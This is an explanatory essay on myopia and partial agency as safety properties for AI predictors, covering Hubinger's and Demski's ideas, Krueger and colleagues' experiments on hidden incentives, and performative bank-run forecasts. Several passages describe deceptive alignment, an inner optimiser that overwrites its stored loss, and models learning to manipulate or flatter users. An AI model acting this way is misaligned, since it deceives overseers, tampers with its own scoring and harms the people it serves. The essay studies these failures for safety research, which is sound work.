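# Myopia and partial agency: does limiting a predictor's horizon stop it from manipulating the world?

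## What myopia and partial agency mean for a predictor

In AI safety research, myopia means choosing each output for its immediate result, with no weight on anything that comes later. LessWrong's wiki entry *Myopia* describes the extreme case as an agent that optimises only for the current query and makes no attempt to influence future outcomes. Partial agency is broader and covers any system that pursues a goal through some channels of influence but leaves others unused. Both ideas bear on predictors, which are systems that answer questions about what is or will be the case and are scored on accuracy. Weather models are predictors, and so are language models that guess the next word of a text. The hope is that a predictor which only answers the present question has no reason to scheme, because scheming would benefit it only later and it gives no weight to later results.

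A machine that only makes forecasts could still scheme. Suppose it forecasts emergency admissions for a hospital whose managers act on the forecasts. It could give a bad forecast on Monday because the managers' response will make the rest of the week easier to predict. It could forecast a quiet night, leading the managers to send staff home and divert ambulances, so that the night turns out quiet. Or it could break into the admissions database and change the record to match its forecast. Only the first strategy clearly needs a long horizon, because the other two improve the machine's score on the forecast it is currently making.

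### How a predictor earns its score

Whether a short horizon removes any of this depends on how training assigns credit. A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer was. The usual loss for probabilities is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. If the predictor gave rain an 80% chance, its loss is about 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't.

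Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. If it puts the chance of rain at 70%, reporting 70% gives it an expected loss of about 0.61, and exaggerating to 90% raises that to about 0.76. This is guaranteed only if the report does not affect the outcome. A rain forecast meets that condition, but a forecast about a hospital does not if the hospital's managers read it.

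Gradient descent improves a predictor by calculating, for each adjustable number in the model, which direction would have lowered the loss, and moving the number slightly that way. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, which it reports as the chance of rain. If w starts at 0.5 and it rains, the slope of the loss is −2, so a step size of 0.05 raises w to 0.6. The calculation holds the rain fixed and compares the losses that different reports would have received.

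An instance is one question, its answer and the score for that answer. For example, a predictor asked "Will it rain on Tuesday?" might answer 80% and receive a score of 0.22. An episode is a longer series of steps that training scores as a unit. For a chess program that learns from wins and losses, an episode is a whole game, so a sacrifice on move 12 can earn credit from a checkmate on move 40. A strictly myopic predictor chooses each answer to get the best score on that instance alone.

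### Where the terms come from

The earliest use of "myopia" in this sense that LessWrong readers found was in Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wanted a safety property that an overseer could verify by looking inside a model, since verifying behaviour means testing every possible input. His myopic agent considers only how best to answer the single question it has been given.

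Hubinger was concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal afterwards. A model has reason to do this only if it gains by cooperating now and defecting later, and a myopic agent has no such gain. Hubinger did not think myopia was sufficient for safety, so he proposed combining it with a task that is safe to do well and with adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave.

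Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised an early worry in the comments under Hubinger's post. A system with a horizon of one second would consume the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half. Limiting the horizon to one question instead of a length of time helps only if grabbing resources would not improve the current answer. Some later work still defines myopia by time. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes myopic goals as those that care about the state of the world at most one time step ahead. It grants that such goals are often corrigible, meaning that they give a system no incentive to resist shutdown, but says that they reduce performance. The word "myopic" is therefore used both for goals about the state of the world one step ahead and for the different goal of scoring well on a single question.

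Hubinger also suggested a way to implement myopia, and credited the analogy to his colleague Scott Garrabrant: a stop-gradient. In deep learning, a stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant when working out slopes. Let S be the score, a the answer, and v the state of the world, which may itself respond to a. The full effect of the answer on the score is

dS/da = ∂S/∂a + (∂S/∂v)(dv/da).

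A stop-gradient on v removes the last term. In the hospital example, training would then reward moving the forecast towards the admissions that occurred, but not the forecast's effect on admissions.

A month later, in *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski brought together Hubinger's "myopia", Garrabrant's "stop-gradients" and his own term, "directionality". He suspected that all three referred to the same phenomenon, and he labelled the essay "very rough intuitions".

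He motivated the stop-gradient with game theory. A strategy a* is a Nash equilibrium when a* = argmax_a f(a, a*), where f is the payoff. The player's strategy enters the payoff twice, first through what the player does and second through the other players, who know the strategy and adapt to it. The player maximises over the first argument and treats the second as fixed. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a known habit of going straight would win more often, because opponents would learn to swerve. Training that rewards only the payoff within a single round never develops this habit, so the example also justifies the label "myopia".

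Directionality starts from the fact that when a belief and reality disagree, we change the belief, never reality. Yet a predictor's loss falls just as much if the fact changes to match the forecast, so the puzzle is how anything can optimise for accuracy in one direction only. Hubinger had used the same case to argue that stop-gradients may be common among agents, because an agent with preferences about the world has a reason to make its model match the world, but not the reverse.

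Demski split a predictor's loss into a legitimate channel, the quality of the prediction on a single instance, and an illegitimate one, the influence of one answer on the data for another. He argued that training optimises only through the legitimate channel, because the gradient does not credit an answer for its benefits to other instances. "This is exactly like myopia", he wrote. That equivalence depends on how he defined the illegitimate channel, which always runs from one instance to another.

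### Partial agency and its critics

Demski called the whole cluster partial agency. Its opposite, full agency, is the idealised limit in which a system uses every channel of influence to reach its goal. *Partial Agency* gives several examples unrelated to prediction.

One example of partial agency is causal decision theory, the view that a choice should depend only on what it would cause. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable forecaster has put a million dollars in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would leave the second box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since your choice now cannot cause the million to appear. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the thousand, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. On Demski's account,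 more channels count as legitimate under evidential decision theory, so causal decision theory is the more partial of the two.

Respecting an off switch is another example of partial agency. A machine with a task to finish could keep people away from the switch, but one that respects the switch doesn't use that influence. Refusing to wirehead is also an example. An agent wireheads when it alters its own values or reward signal until the world as it stands satisfies them. An agent that refuses should change the world to fit its goal and leave the goal alone. This is the reverse of prediction, where the predictor should change its predictions to fit the world and leave the world alone.

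Before the essay, Demski had mostly worked on removing barriers to full agency. He assumed that all agents would tend towards full agency in the long run, and that this tendency would defeat attempts to engineer partial agency. By September 2019 he was less sure, partly because partial agency seemed to be everywhere in nature. In the comments, he gave the example of evolution, which favours a gene that cuts rivals' reproduction as much as it favours one that raises its carriers' reproduction, even where the population as a whole suffers.

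This raises what he called the partial agency paradox. If a selection process rewards success through only some channels, why doesn't a competitor that exploits the remaining channels win? He tentatively answered that selection processes favour partial agency by default. Learning requires doing roughly the same thing many times and getting feedback, so it divides experience into pieces, and effects that extend from one piece into another get little credit. He did not claim that every learning algorithm must work this way.

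Demski called the concept of partial agency "probably confused" and the division into partial and full very crude. He admitted that it makes little sense to call an agent partial because it declines to wirehead, and that a myopic agent might simply have an unusual time preference. His doubts were justified, because the agents in the examples all leave a channel of influence unused, but for quite different reasons. A myopic agent does not value what the channel would affect. An agent that follows causal decision theory denies that its choice has any effect through the channel. An agent that will not wirehead has values that wireheading would fail to serve, so it is hard to see what it gives up by refusing.

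Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in the comments on the essay. He argued that we want accurate beliefs as a means to other things, not for their own sake, so the distinction between means and ends might explain more than the distinction between partial and full agency. Demski replied that this still doesn't explain why we change our beliefs to fit reality and not the reverse, and that in machine learning accuracy is essentially built in as the end. Demski's reply seems the better argument for predictors, since a predictor's training signal is the gap between its answer and the fact, and includes no further purpose that would limit how the gap may be closed.

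Shah's second, stronger objection was that a model that can reason, if it really is trying to maximise some simple function of how the world goes, can work out for itself that the unused channels are valuable. Hubinger added that training may find full agents more easily than partial ones because they may be simpler, and that a deceptive full agent could pass for a myopic one. In defence, Demski claimed only that training can favour partial agency as long as "the rules of the game remain intact". That leaves open what a capable inner optimiser (a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal) might do to the rules.

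### Weights on scores

The essay became the first of six posts in Demski's sequence *Partial Agency* (2019), which aimed to analyse his concept of agency. In October he gave a formal definition. An ordinary objective adds up rewards using the same weights for every decision, while a generalised objective lets the weights differ between decisions. It assigns each decision n a function f_n, where f_n(i) is the weight given to reward i in that decision.

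Demski called an objective absolutely myopic if f_n(n) = 1 and every other weight is zero. He also proposed a broader definition, under which an objective is myopic whenever its weights depend on n, so that no single list f(i) works for every decision.

Suppose a predictor answers three questions, and higher scores are better. If it answers the first question as well as it can, it scores 8, 6 and 6 points. It can instead give a worse first answer that makes the third question easy, and then it scores 6, 6 and 11. The table shows the weights on the three scores under four objectives, with the weighted totals for the two options at question 1.

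| Objective | Weights at question 1 | Weights at question 2 | Weights at question 3 | Good answer against spoiled answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute myopia | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 8 against 6 |
| One question ahead | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 14 against 12 |
| Fixed discount | 1, ½, ¼ | 1, ½, ¼ | 1, ½, ¼ | 12.5 against 11.75 |
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 20 against 23 |

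With these scores, only the predictor with equal weights spoils its answer. The predictor with a fixed discount would also do so if the third score rose from 11 to 15, because the spoiled answer would then total 12.75, against 12.5 for the unspoiled one. Absolute myopia is attractive as a safety property because no score on question 3, however large, would affect the predictor's choice.

A predictor is myopic in the wide sense if the weights it uses at one decision conflict with those it uses at another. In the table, absolute myopia and the one-question-ahead rule both qualify, because their weights shift as the questions go by. The fixed discount does not, although most people would call it short-sighted. Suppose the one-question-ahead predictor can give up 1 point on question 2 to gain 3 on question 3. At question 2 it weights the two scores equally, so it accepts the trade. At question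 1 it gave weight to the score on question 2 but none to the score on question 3, so it would have blocked the trade if it could. Decision theorists call this conflict dynamic inconsistency.

The weights do not determine behaviour by themselves, because each decision also depends on what the other decisions will be. Demski wanted the later decisions to be in approximate equilibrium with one another, given the earlier ones. He wanted to rule out bargaining between decisions, because it would recover the gains that the weights exclude and the system would drift back towards full agency.

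*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes how this could happen without any communication. In its example, each agent in a chain can press a button. An agent loses something by pressing but gains if its predecessors pressed theirs. If it expects them to reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that if it presses, they pressed too, and that it comes out ahead. It then presses without sacrificing anything now for a later gain. So even a correct set of weights does not protect against every way of reasoning about them.

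Demski offered an alternative definition of myopia as the refusal to take certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that raise at least one score and lower none. An agent that takes every Pareto improvement must behave as if it had one fixed list of weights. The spoiled answer in the example is not a Pareto improvement, because it lowers the score on question 1. For a clearer case, suppose two answers both score 8 on question 1, and one of them would also raise the score on question 3 from 6 to 11. An absolutely myopic predictor has no reason to prefer that answer, and may well choose the other.

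This definition can describe a predictor that declines to profit from a self-fulfilling forecast, which no choice of the weights f_n(i) can express. Demski was still unhappy with it because it is purely negative. It describes a myopic agent as forgoing some possible gain without specifying what the agent is trying to do, so nobody could train towards it. Some months later, when a reader complained of still not knowing what "myopia" meant, Demski replied that any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty.

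### Which scores count, and which routes to a score

Self-fulfilling forecasts show how myopia and directionality differ. Myopia limits which scores count, and directionality limits which ways of influencing a score count. The two limits exclude the same behaviour as long as all illegitimate influence runs from one instance to another, as it did in Demski's original argument. But when a forecast improves its own score by changing the outcome it predicts, the influence stays within a single instance, and only directionality rules it out.

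Wei Dai gave an example in a comment on *Partial Agency*. Suppose training produces an inner optimiser whose goal is a low value in the memory location that stores its loss. For a long time, the best way to achieve this is to answer questions well, so the model looks excellent. But a sufficiently capable version might find an output that exploits a flaw in the software reading its answers, take over the computer, and overwrite the loss or the stored correct answer. It could do all of this while answering a single question, just to improve its score on that question.

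Another commenter thought this unlikely, because trained models should end up with goals that are simple to specify in terms of their inputs, and a goal about a memory location requires a detailed model of the computer. Dai answered that the simple goals would score worse on sufficiently varied data, so enough further training might favour the goal about memory. A third commenter described how that goal could arise without such pressure. A model that starts with the goal of giving accurate answers may learn that accurate answers always coincide with a certain stored value, and its goal may shift from the answers to the value. Nobody in the exchange cited an experiment, but if a model of this kind did arise, a per-question horizon would give no protection against it.

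Demski agreed that the notions are not equivalent and replied that "myopia may be a generally weaker condition". He maintained that directionality implies myopia, which seems right for a predictor. If a predictor gets no credit for gains that come through changes to the world, it gets none for making a later question easier, since that gain also comes through the world. Myopia does not imply directionality, however. A predictor can satisfy f_n(i) = 0 for every i other than n and still do better by announcing a bank run that its own announcement causes, because the gain comes on the same question.

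## Spoiling one answer to make the next question easier

Giving a bad forecast on Monday lowers the hospital predictor's total loss for the week, but Demski argued in *Partial Agency* that ordinary training usually does not encourage this kind of behavior, because the credit for the easier questions goes to the wrong part of the network.

### Where the credit goes

In a small example network, the weight u affects only the answer to question 1 and the weight v affects only the answer to question 2. Moving u away from its best value for question 1 raises the loss on that question by 0.1, but it also changes the world so that question 2 becomes easy, which lowers the loss on question 2 by 1. Gradient descent treats the data of question 2 as fixed, just as a stop-gradient would, so it ignores u's effect on that data and adjusts u using only the slope of the loss on question 1. Training therefore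 moves u back to the value that is best for question 1. Training on question 2 changes only v, which did not make the question easy.

Real networks reuse the same weights for many questions. By chance, the parts of the network that make the sacrifice on question 1 may also be the ones that exploit it on question 2. The gain then strengthens them, and the network may learn to manipulate its data. Demski thought this situation was fragile. Any other part that can answer the easy question takes a share of the reinforcement, and he compared such parts to parasites because they benefit from the manipulation without making the sacrifice. Suppose reinforcement is proportional to the saving and twenty parts share it equally. Each gets 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 the manipulative part loses on question 1. Parts that give their best answer to question 1 avoid that loss, so they grow stronger and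 eventually take over.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards for its actions, can credit earlier actions for a later reward. Supervised learning, which trains on questions with known answers, treats a good score on question 2 as the result of the answer to question 2 alone. The protection Demski described therefore depends on the training rule, and a designer could lose it by changing the rule while keeping the same loss. The protection is also weaker if the network contains an inner optimiser, because a single structure could then plan to spoil one answer and benefit from the easier question that follows.

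### The assumption of independent data

Rohin Shah offered a simpler explanation of the myopia in the comments. Learning algorithms usually assume that data points are drawn independently from one fixed source. For a supervised learner, each data point is a question paired with its correct answer, and the algorithm cannot represent the possibility that one of its answers changed a later pair. In reinforcement learning, a data point is a whole episode, and training gives no credit for effects on later episodes. If Shah was right, the independence assumption explains the myopia, and the parasites add little to that explanation.

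Demski at first accepted this, but later decided that independence was irrelevant. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning that considers every computable hypothesis, favours simple ones at the start, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. It doesn't assume independence, because a hypothesis can describe the entire sequence of data, including how earlier forecasts affect later events. Demski argued that it still would not systematically learn to manipulate.

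A mixture of two hypotheses shows why. The manipulator starts with 90% of the weight and the free rider with 10%, and the announced forecast is their weighted average. On every odd-numbered question, the manipulator skews its forecast and assigns the actual outcome a probability of only 0.4, while the free rider assigns it 0.5. As long as the manipulator has more than half the weight, the skewed announcement makes the next question easy, and both hypotheses assign 0.95 to the right answer. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The 0.95s cancel, so each pair of questions shifts the odds by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 in favour of the free rider. After ten pairs, the manipulator's odds have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 0.97 to 1. It then has less than half the weight, too little to skew the announcement enough, so the manipulation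 stops.

The free rider ends up with more weight because Bayes' rule updates each hypothesis without regard to how much it contributed to the announced forecast. Reinforcement learning must account for that contribution, because its updates depend on which action the system took.

Shah replied that he had meant independence only as a particularly clean example, so little disagreement remained. Demski seems right that myopia and independence are different. A system that predicts the next item in a sequence can use all the earlier items and still optimize each forecast only for accuracy on that next item.

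His Bayesian argument needs a free rider that predicts the easy question as well as the manipulator does. Suppose the free rider gives only 0.6 to the right answer on the even-numbered questions because it doesn't anticipate the manipulation's effects. Each pair of questions then multiplies the free rider's odds relative to the manipulator by (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.4 × 0.95), or about 0.79, so the manipulator's relative weight grows. Demski later pointed out that a Bayesian mixture can come to favour hypotheses that steer events towards outcomes only they predict. So crowding-out works against manipulation that makes the world easier for every hypothesis to predict, but fails when only the manipulator can foresee the results.

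### The dispute over evolution

A commenter called Ofer suspected that evolutionary algorithms would behave differently. These algorithms keep a population of models, copy those that score well, discard those that score badly, and make random changes. Ofer argued that a parameter value that lowers future losses might be more likely to survive to the end of training than one that lowers the present loss but greatly raises later ones.

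Demski doubted that the effect would last, since the value could mutate away towards the end. Ofer answered that this becomes less likely the more changes it takes to make a model fully myopic, and that a non-myopic model which appears only for part of training could also be dangerous. Demski also objected that evolution compares candidates on repeated trials, so it needs an environment that somebody can reset or simulate, and a robot learning live in the world can't reset its surroundings.

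Ofer then gave a more specific example in which the labels on question 1 are random, so no model can beat chance there, but a model with a large value of a certain parameter makes question 2 more predictable. Gradient descent does not push the parameter up. Ofer claimed that evolution would, because models with the large value would do better on question 2. Demski asked why they would do better than the others. If the whole population faces the same question 2, the models that made it easier gain no advantage over the rest. Ofer agreed that his example was confused and, in November 2019, marked his original comment as apparently incorrect.

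Demski's reply assumes that the whole population shares one stream of questions. If each model had its own copy of the world, a model that made its later questions easier would be the only one to benefit.

### Two small tests

Experiments of that kind already existed. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained populations of very small learners, each in a private copy of its environment, and found that selection could lead them to sacrifice present performance. They did not design the work to test Demski's argument and do not cite it. An earlier version by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a 2019 workshop, before Demski's essay. The machine learning in these experiments is now dated, but they directly test the logic of his argument.

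Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's future data caused by the learner's own outputs. For example, a news recommender can change who uses the site or what a given person likes to read. Such a shift isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make them brake in time, which changes the data it later receives.

Krueger and his co-authors say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve a learner's performance. It is hidden when the learner would not adopt that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. In these terms, Demski claims that ordinary supervised training hides the incentive to spoil one answer to improve the next.

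The test for supervised learning has no inputs. At every step, the predictor guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but if the predictor guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, then y₁ is exactly 0 at the next step, so guessing 0 for it gives no error.

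If the predictor guesses g for y₂, its expected squared error on y₂ is 1 + g². Guessing just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and reduces it by σ² at the next step. If σ² is 1, a predictor that always does this has an average total error of about 1.25 per step, against 2 for one that always guesses 0. Gradient descent, however, follows the slope of 1 + g², which is 2g, so it moves any positive guess back towards 0, whatever the size of σ².

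For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
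| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that cooperates with probability c earns (c − 1)/2 per round in the long run, so constant cooperation earns 0 and constant defection earns −½. The discount rate is 0, so later rewards don't count in training. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, which is the behaviour the researchers wanted in this test. A learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to increase its next reward.

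In the dilemma, a single number sets the learner's probability of defecting, and the learner is trained with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. In the guessing test, the learner is trained with plain gradient descent. The learners passed both tests, since they almost never made the sacrifice.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, every T steps, overwrites the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss, the rewards and the discount rate of 0 stayed the same. Yet large populations with short intervals between selections often failed both tests. In the dilemma, the researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and found that they cooperated only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

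### Two ways for myopia to fail

The obvious explanation is that selection works over a longer period than the training inside each learner. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. This fits the explanation, because a one-step score includes no later reward that could make up for a sacrifice.

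Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when T was 1, and it scored each learner only on the final step of the interval. The second explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so it probably collects the reward for that earlier move. Selection then favours cooperators, although their present choice did not cause the reward.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. A defector earns ½ if the last move in its environment was cooperation and −½ if it was defection. If one learner switches to defection, it earns ½, and selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the original defector earns −½, while the copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated. One step later, both defectors earn −½ and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins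 to replace the defectors with cooperators.

A control experiment used Q-learning without a population. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, each estimate was the average of all past rewards for that action, and the learner chose at random 10% of the time. The discount rate was again 0. In three of the five runs shown in the main results, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

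If the learner's previous move were cooperation half the time, defection would average 0 and cooperation −½, and the learner would settle on defection. But while it has a habit of cooperating, its previous move was cooperation 95% of the time, so cooperation averages −0.05. Its occasional random defections average 0.45, which slowly raises its estimate of the payoff from defection. When that estimate overtakes the one for cooperation, the learner switches. It then earns −½ almost every time it defects, and the estimate drops until it returns to cooperating. In the failed runs, the two estimates stayed close together at around −0.07.

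Only 10 of the 30 runs failed, and those 10 needed a start that the researchers set by hand. They gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and fixed the opening state as cooperation. Without this kind of start, the learner always learned to defect. Once the cooperative pattern began, though, it lasted, and the researchers still found it in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

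The Q-learning result limits Demski's argument more than the failure over longer stretches does, because training on the sum of several rewards can be expected to produce a learner that plans for several rewards. Q-learning with a discount rate of 0 credits each reward only to the action immediately before it, as Demski assumed, yet it can still sustain a sacrifice. The same habit produces both the sacrifice and the gain, and such a simple learner has no other parts to act as parasites. Demski thought this coincidence would be fragile in a large network. The learner also in effect infers its earlier moves from its present one, much like the button-pressing agents in the chain, but it does so through a running average rather than by reasoning.

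### Giving the benefit to someone else

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates in copy 1 has moved to copy 2 by the time the reward for cooperating arrives, so the learner now in copy 1 collects it. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

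Population-based training compares learners with one another, so a learner that cooperates is hurt both by losing reward and by raising a rival's score. The next occupant corresponds to Demski's parasite, because it benefits from the easy step without having given up any reward to create it.

In both small tests, context swapping reduced the sacrifice almost to the level of learners trained without selection. The exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run ended with the learner mostly cooperating, even from the hand-set start.

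These results largely resolve the dispute between Demski and Ofer. Demski was right about populations that share one stream of questions, because a model that makes a question easier helps its competitors as much as itself. Ofer's withdrawn conclusion holds for population-based training with private environments, where a model and its later copies can benefit from the easier questions that follow a spoiled answer. Context swapping brings the private case close to the shared one.

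Demski's point about simulation still matters. Population-based training needed up to 1,000 copies of the dilemma, which were easy to make, but nobody can copy a hospital and its managers 1,000 times. If several predictors forecast for the same hospital, they all benefit when one makes the week easier to predict.

### A simulated news recommender

To test whether the same thing could happen in a more realistic setting, Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, and the recommender receives the user's type and chooses an article for the top position. The user then clicks on an article according to their interests. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click and is scored on accuracy.

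Each recommendation raises the user type's loyalty in proportion to its interest in the top article, and more loyal types visit more often. It also raises the type's interest in that kind of article, an effect that is modeled on the finding that people tend to believe a claim more when they have seen it before. In the standard settings, loyalty grows by 0.03 times the user type's interest, and interest grows by 0.003 before the simulation rescales it.

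Small changes in loyalty soon have a large effect, because the chance of a visit depends exponentially on loyalty. If a user type has the maximum interest of 1 in the articles it receives, 100 visits raise its loyalty by 3. Its odds of visiting relative to a type whose loyalty has not changed then grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. In the experiments, a single user type usually dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

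The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each with 20 recommenders. With population-based training, which applied selection every 10 steps, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and further. The difference appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, recommenders under selection caused less shift than the others at the same accuracy. Krueger and his co-authors infer that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

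Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here when the researchers combined it with population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. They suggest that the copies of the site become different over time, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another. In the dilemma, but not here, every copy has the same payoffs and differs only in the last move. A remedy that needs interchangeable worlds will work badly wherever the learner's influence has made them different, which is where it is most needed.

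The simulation is weaker evidence of deliberate sacrifice than the two small tests. In those tests, a sacrifice lowers the current score, whereas the recommender can improve its predictions and reshape its audience at the same time by showing people what they already like. The audience would also shift without any selection, because the researchers built that shift into the simulation. They found that selection increases it, but only when users started out roughly evenly spread among the types and loyalty changed faster than interests.

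### Training on feedback from users

The most important version of this problem today involves language models that learn from their users' reactions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback. An answer from one version can therefore affect the people whose ratings train the next version.

A developer could also create an outer loop by accident. Suppose a company gives several versions of a model to separate groups of users for a month, then keeps the version with the best ratings. Each version has something like a private world, so a version that trained its users to be easy to please would keep the benefit. The company would be selecting for results over a month, even if it had trained every version with a discount rate of 0. But cooperation in the dilemma needed large populations and frequent selection, so a monthly choice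 among a few versions may be too weak to produce the effect.

Companies have a commercial reason to prefer longer horizons. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) analyses a recommender whose users may leave when they dislike what they see. In one example, the myopic policy keeps showing the category that 80% of users are expected to like, and never tries another category that would have kept some users longer. The paper proves that the best policy can, in some cases, outperform a myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor. An operator who sees users leaving may well decide to train for retention, and the incentive to shape those users then becomes part of the objective.

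A change in users' behaviour does not by itself show that a recommender has sacrificed one rating to improve later ones. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which sets out a framework for a field experiment, explains that a recommender that rarely shows someone a category gets little evidence about whether they would like it. The neglect can therefore continue even though the system gains nothing from it. To demonstrate a sacrifice, researchers would have to find a model that gets a worse rating now and better ratings later because of it. They would also have to check, as context swapping does, whether the behaviour disappears when another model receives the benefit.

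Most findings on language models concern a simpler kind of manipulation. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on user feedback, and that the models learned to target susceptible users when those users' traits were visible. Manipulating a susceptible user can earn a good rating from that user immediately, so the model sacrifices no immediate reward, and crowding-out would not stop it from learning to manipulate in this way.

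Flattery works in the same way. *Position* (2026), an essay calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that models learn to echo users' beliefs and validate doubtful ideas because such answers do well in short-horizon evaluations. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering. Because the good rating comes immediately, a training rule that ignores later ratings will still reward a flattering answer, even if the answer harms the user much later.

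## A bank-run forecast that brings about the bank run

A predictor scored on accuracy can raise its score as quickly as a flattering chatbot can if its forecast changes the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for such a forecast in 2020. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this concern, as it applies to AI systems that only answer questions, to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke.

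The classical theory of scoring rules excludes the problem by assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event".

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Its forecaster answers one question and receives one score, so it has no later score to improve. If it announces the probability p, the true probability becomes f(p). The paper counts a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when its own effect on the outcome is taken into account. The paper assumes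 that the forecaster knows f and that the people asking the question do not.

### The scores in the bank-run example

In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI announces the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability of a run then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 10% leaves depositors calm enough for 10% to be right, and a forecast of 90% alarms them enough for 90% to be right.

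The quadratic score is twice the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. Higher scores are better. A forecaster that announces a 90% chance of a run scores 2 × 0.9 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.98 if the run happens and −0.62 if it doesn't. If the true probability is also 90%, its expected score is 0.82.

With a little algebra, the expected score becomes

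f(p)² + (1 − f(p))² − 2(p − f(p))².

The sum of the two squares measures how predictable the outcome is. It equals 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for a fair coin. The last term is a penalty for announcing anything other than the true probability. In ordinary forecasting, the forecaster controls only the penalty, so it scores best by announcing the true probability. In the bank example, the forecaster also controls how predictable the outcome is. The figures in this table are calculated from the paper's function.

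| Announced probability | True probability | Predictability | Penalty | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82, so the score gives the predictor no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive over one that will probably fail. The honest forecast of 60% scores only 0.52, because the outcome is then close to a coin toss.

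The best-scoring announcement is 100%. It overstates the chance of a run by about 5 points, which lowers the score by 0.006, but the outcome is more predictable than under either of the two accurate forecasts, which tie, and this raises the score by 0.078. A fully myopic forecaster therefore pushes the chance of a run to about 95%, even though an accurate forecast of 10% was available.

The forecaster chooses the run only because panic is slightly more predictable than calm in this example. Announcing 0% still leaves an 8.1% chance of a run, while announcing 100% leaves a 5.4% chance of no run. If these two figures were swapped, the same forecaster would announce 0%.

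Log loss leads to the same choice. The loss is infinite if a forecast of 100% turns out wrong, so the forecaster stops at about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94% and gives an expected loss of about 0.25. Its best reassuring forecast, between 5% and 6%, gives an expected loss of about 0.30. Limiting the forecaster to one question doesn't change its forecast, though training that treats each outcome as fixed would.

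### Why the best forecast is rarely honest

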